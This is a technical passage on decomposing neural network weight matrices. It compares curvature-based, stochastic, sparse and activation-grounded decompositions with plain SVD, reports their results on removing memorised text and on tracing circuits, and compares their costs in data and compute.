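Adding a small multiple ε of uvᵀ to W changes the loss by about ε(uᵀg)(vᵀx). The average square of this change measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction of weight space. An approximation called K-FAC treats gradients and inputs as independent, which makes the curvature (uᵀGu)(vᵀCv). If uᵢ and vⱼ are eigenvectors of G and C with eigenvalues λᵢ and μⱼ, this is simply λᵢμⱼ. The weights become

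W = Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, with kᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Any read direction can now pair with any write direction, so a 3,072 × 768 matrix has about 2.4 million terms instead of 768. Ranking terms by λᵢμⱼ leaves out the size of each coefficient kᵢⱼ, whereas the plain SVD ranks terms only by their size in W. The method doesn't resolve superposition, because both sets of eigenvectors are orthogonal. In the three-feature example, C is a multiple of the identity, so the read directions remain arbitrary.

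Merullo and colleagues use this basis to separate memorised text from general abilities. A memorised passage has high curvature in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage. If each of 1,000 passages has curvature 1 along its own direction, the average along each direction is only 0.001, while a direction along which every input has curvature 0.1 still averages 0.1. Memorisation should therefore appear in the directions with the lowest average curvature.

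The activations of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, fit this expectation. At the MLP input in layer 22, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions 23 per cent more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26 per cent more strongly. Plain singular vectors separated the two kinds of text in only a few places, and without a consistent order.

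Merullo and colleagues then deleted low-curvature terms from three layers, keeping 60 per cent of the total curvature. They compared the edit with a plain truncated SVD and with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of the unwanted text to learn which weights to delete. The table gives the share of memorised passages that the model still reproduced exactly. None of the methods used the historical quotations in making their edits.

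| Edit | Training text, 7B | Quotations, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Quotations, 1B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| Low curvature removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| Plain truncated SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 | 39.6% | 26.94 |

On the larger model, the plain SVD does about as well as the curvature basis, while on the smaller model the curvature basis is clearly better at suppressing quotations. The plain SVD may do well on the larger model because large gains and high input energy tend to coincide, as the overlap measurements of Staats and colleagues suggest, though Merullo and colleagues did not test this directly. Both edits needed memorised examples to choose which layers to change.

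The curvature edit also did better than the SVD edit in an image classifier that had memorised random labels for a tenth of its training images. Both edits cut the share of memorised labels the classifier predicted from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. The curvature edit recovered the true label for 66.5 per cent of those images, and the SVD edit for 58.9 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 per cent to 71.7 per cent with the curvature edit and to 67.8 per cent with the SVD edit.

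The curvature edit affected other abilities of the 7B model unevenly.

| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy barely fell on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent on rarer kinds, such as a company's chief executive. The model may memorise its arithmetic, but Merullo and colleagues note that low-curvature directions could equally contain precise mechanisms that few inputs need.

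### Components that need not be orthogonal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, drop orthogonality and the limit on number. They write each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ,

where n can exceed the rank. Infinitely many such sums exist, so the method needs another way to choose among them. It favours components that the network can mostly do without on any one input.

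For each component, a very small network takes the measurement vᵀx and predicts an importance between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the component by a random number between its importance and 1. A component with importance 0 may keep all, some or none of its strength, and one with importance 1 stays intact. Training then minimises three things together:

- the difference between W and the sum of the components;
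- the difference between the original outputs and those of the randomly weakened network;
- the total importance over all components.

Because the weakening is random, a component can have low importance only if the output survives many combinations of deletions.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network stores five features in two dimensions, where the features can form a regular pentagon. The SVD would then return two arbitrary directions. The method started with 20 components and kept five, which matched the features with a cosine similarity of 1.000. It did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions. However, each feature in these networks has its own input unit, so the correct read directions are coordinate axes, and one could have read the features from the columns of W.

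A harder test used an MLP with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 functions, one for each input feature. The method split the input matrix into 100 components, one per function, although its rank can't exceed 50. The method split the output matrix into 50 components that were active together on every input, which suggests that the network uses that matrix as a single unit.

Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the pentagon network, so that five features passed through it in two dimensions. The method returned only two components for the identity, and both were important on almost every input. The layer W = 1.5 I in our three-feature example would behave the same way. When only f₁ is present, the output is 1.5f₁. The term f₁f₁ᵀ supplies f₁ and the other two terms together supply 0.5f₁, so removing any of the three would change the output. The three features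 are real, but they are features of the layer's inputs, since the layer itself scales every direction in the plane equally.

The paper compares the method with an earlier decomposition of the same kind, not with plain SVD. The results depend on the weight given to the importance penalty and, in the networks with several MLPs, on the random seed. All the test networks are small.

### Sparse factors

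Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, apply a simpler idea to pretrained language models. They also approximate W by a sum of terms uᵢvᵢᵀ, and they minimise the same C-weighted output error as Lemma 4. However, they limit the number of non-zero entries instead of the rank, so that most entries of the u's and v's are zero. No formula gives the best u's and v's under this limit, so the method alternates between improving each set.

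Yan and colleagues then rank the terms by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top ones, and replace the others with their average values. In GPT-2 small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, they preserved the behaviour with fewer connections than two trained alternatives needed. The alternatives were a *transcoder*, which is a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP, and VPD, a successor to stochastic parameter decomposition.

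They also compared their method with a full SVD of GPT-2's W_out in layer 8. The SVD reproduces the matrix exactly, but it needed more connections than their method to preserve the same task behaviour. So did an exact decomposition in a random basis. Counting connections strongly favours sparse terms, since every singular pair of this matrix uses all 3,072 neurons and all 768 stream coordinates. The comparison is good evidence that sparse terms give circuits with fewer connections, but not that singular vectors are less meaningful.

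Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. A read direction that uses only a few neurons is easy to interpret, but looking for a write direction with few non-zero stream coordinates is harder to justify, since the stream's axes have no special status.

Yan and colleagues also did not use many more terms than the SVD has. For their most detailed analysis of GPT-2, they factorised W_out in all 12 layers and obtained 9,208 terms, or about 767 per layer, just under the maximum rank of 768. They used ordinary text to label six of the terms ranked highest for a number-comparison task. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to syntax or named entities.

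The method also works without data, with the identity in place of C. With three-quarters of the connections removed, this version approximated the weights better than the version that used real inputs (relative error 0.366 against 0.415) but preserved the model's predictions less well. Lemma 4 describes the same trade-off for low-rank maps.

### Components tied to activation features

Weights alone don't determine a unique decomposition, so Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to narrow the choice. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream together with a set of weight components. Each feature of the autoencoder switches on one component, so the approximate output is

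ŷ = Σ (vᵢᵀx)uᵢ, summed over the features active for that token.

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the error in reconstructing the stream, with an average of 32 active features per token. Earlier methods also required the components to add up to W, but Cao and colleagues dropped that condition after finding it gave mixed or worse results. The components therefore reproduce what the layer does on real text and describe the matrix only indirectly.

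They decomposed one matrix in each of three models. For the first MLP of GPT-2 small, they used 24,576 components, 32 times the maximum rank. To test whether components have recognisable meanings, they gave a language model four texts that activate one component and one text that activates another, and asked it to find the odd one out, which guessing would achieve 20 per cent of the time. They also tested whether deleting the components that most affected a chosen feature changed that feature more selectively than deleting random components did.

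| Measure | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out found | activation-grounded | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| | transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Selectivity of edits, relative to random | activation-grounded | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| | transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The new method performs much better than VPD, but in some columns it only matches the transcoder or does worse. Cao and colleagues describe earlier SVD work as limited in interpretability, yet these comparisons don't include singular vectors. It would be straightforward to run the odd-one-out test on singular vectors too.

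Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and traced the indirect-object circuit through them. They found components for repeated names in a duplicate-token head and linked them to inhibition head 8.6. Deleting one query component and one key component from head 8.6 largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Some components were still too broad, such as one that responded to the token after any name, when the circuit needs the token after "John" in particular.

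### The cost in data and compute

The SVD needs only the weights. Computing the curvature basis took about 20 million tokens of text and required gradients as well as activations. Sparse weight decomposition needed a few thousand tokens for one GPT-2 matrix, but 20.6 million to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices, including fine-tuning to repair the accumulated errors. Each single-matrix decomposition by Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens.

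The difference in computation is even larger. The SVD of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the size Cao and colleagues analysed in Qwen-3-8B, takes roughly a trillion arithmetic operations. Running 2 billion tokens through the model up to that matrix takes about ten million times as many, and training the components adds more. The SVD is therefore practical for every matrix at every saved checkpoint. Among the alternatives, only the zero-data version of sparse weight decomposition also works from a checkpoint alone, and Yan and colleagues propose using it to follow circuits through training.
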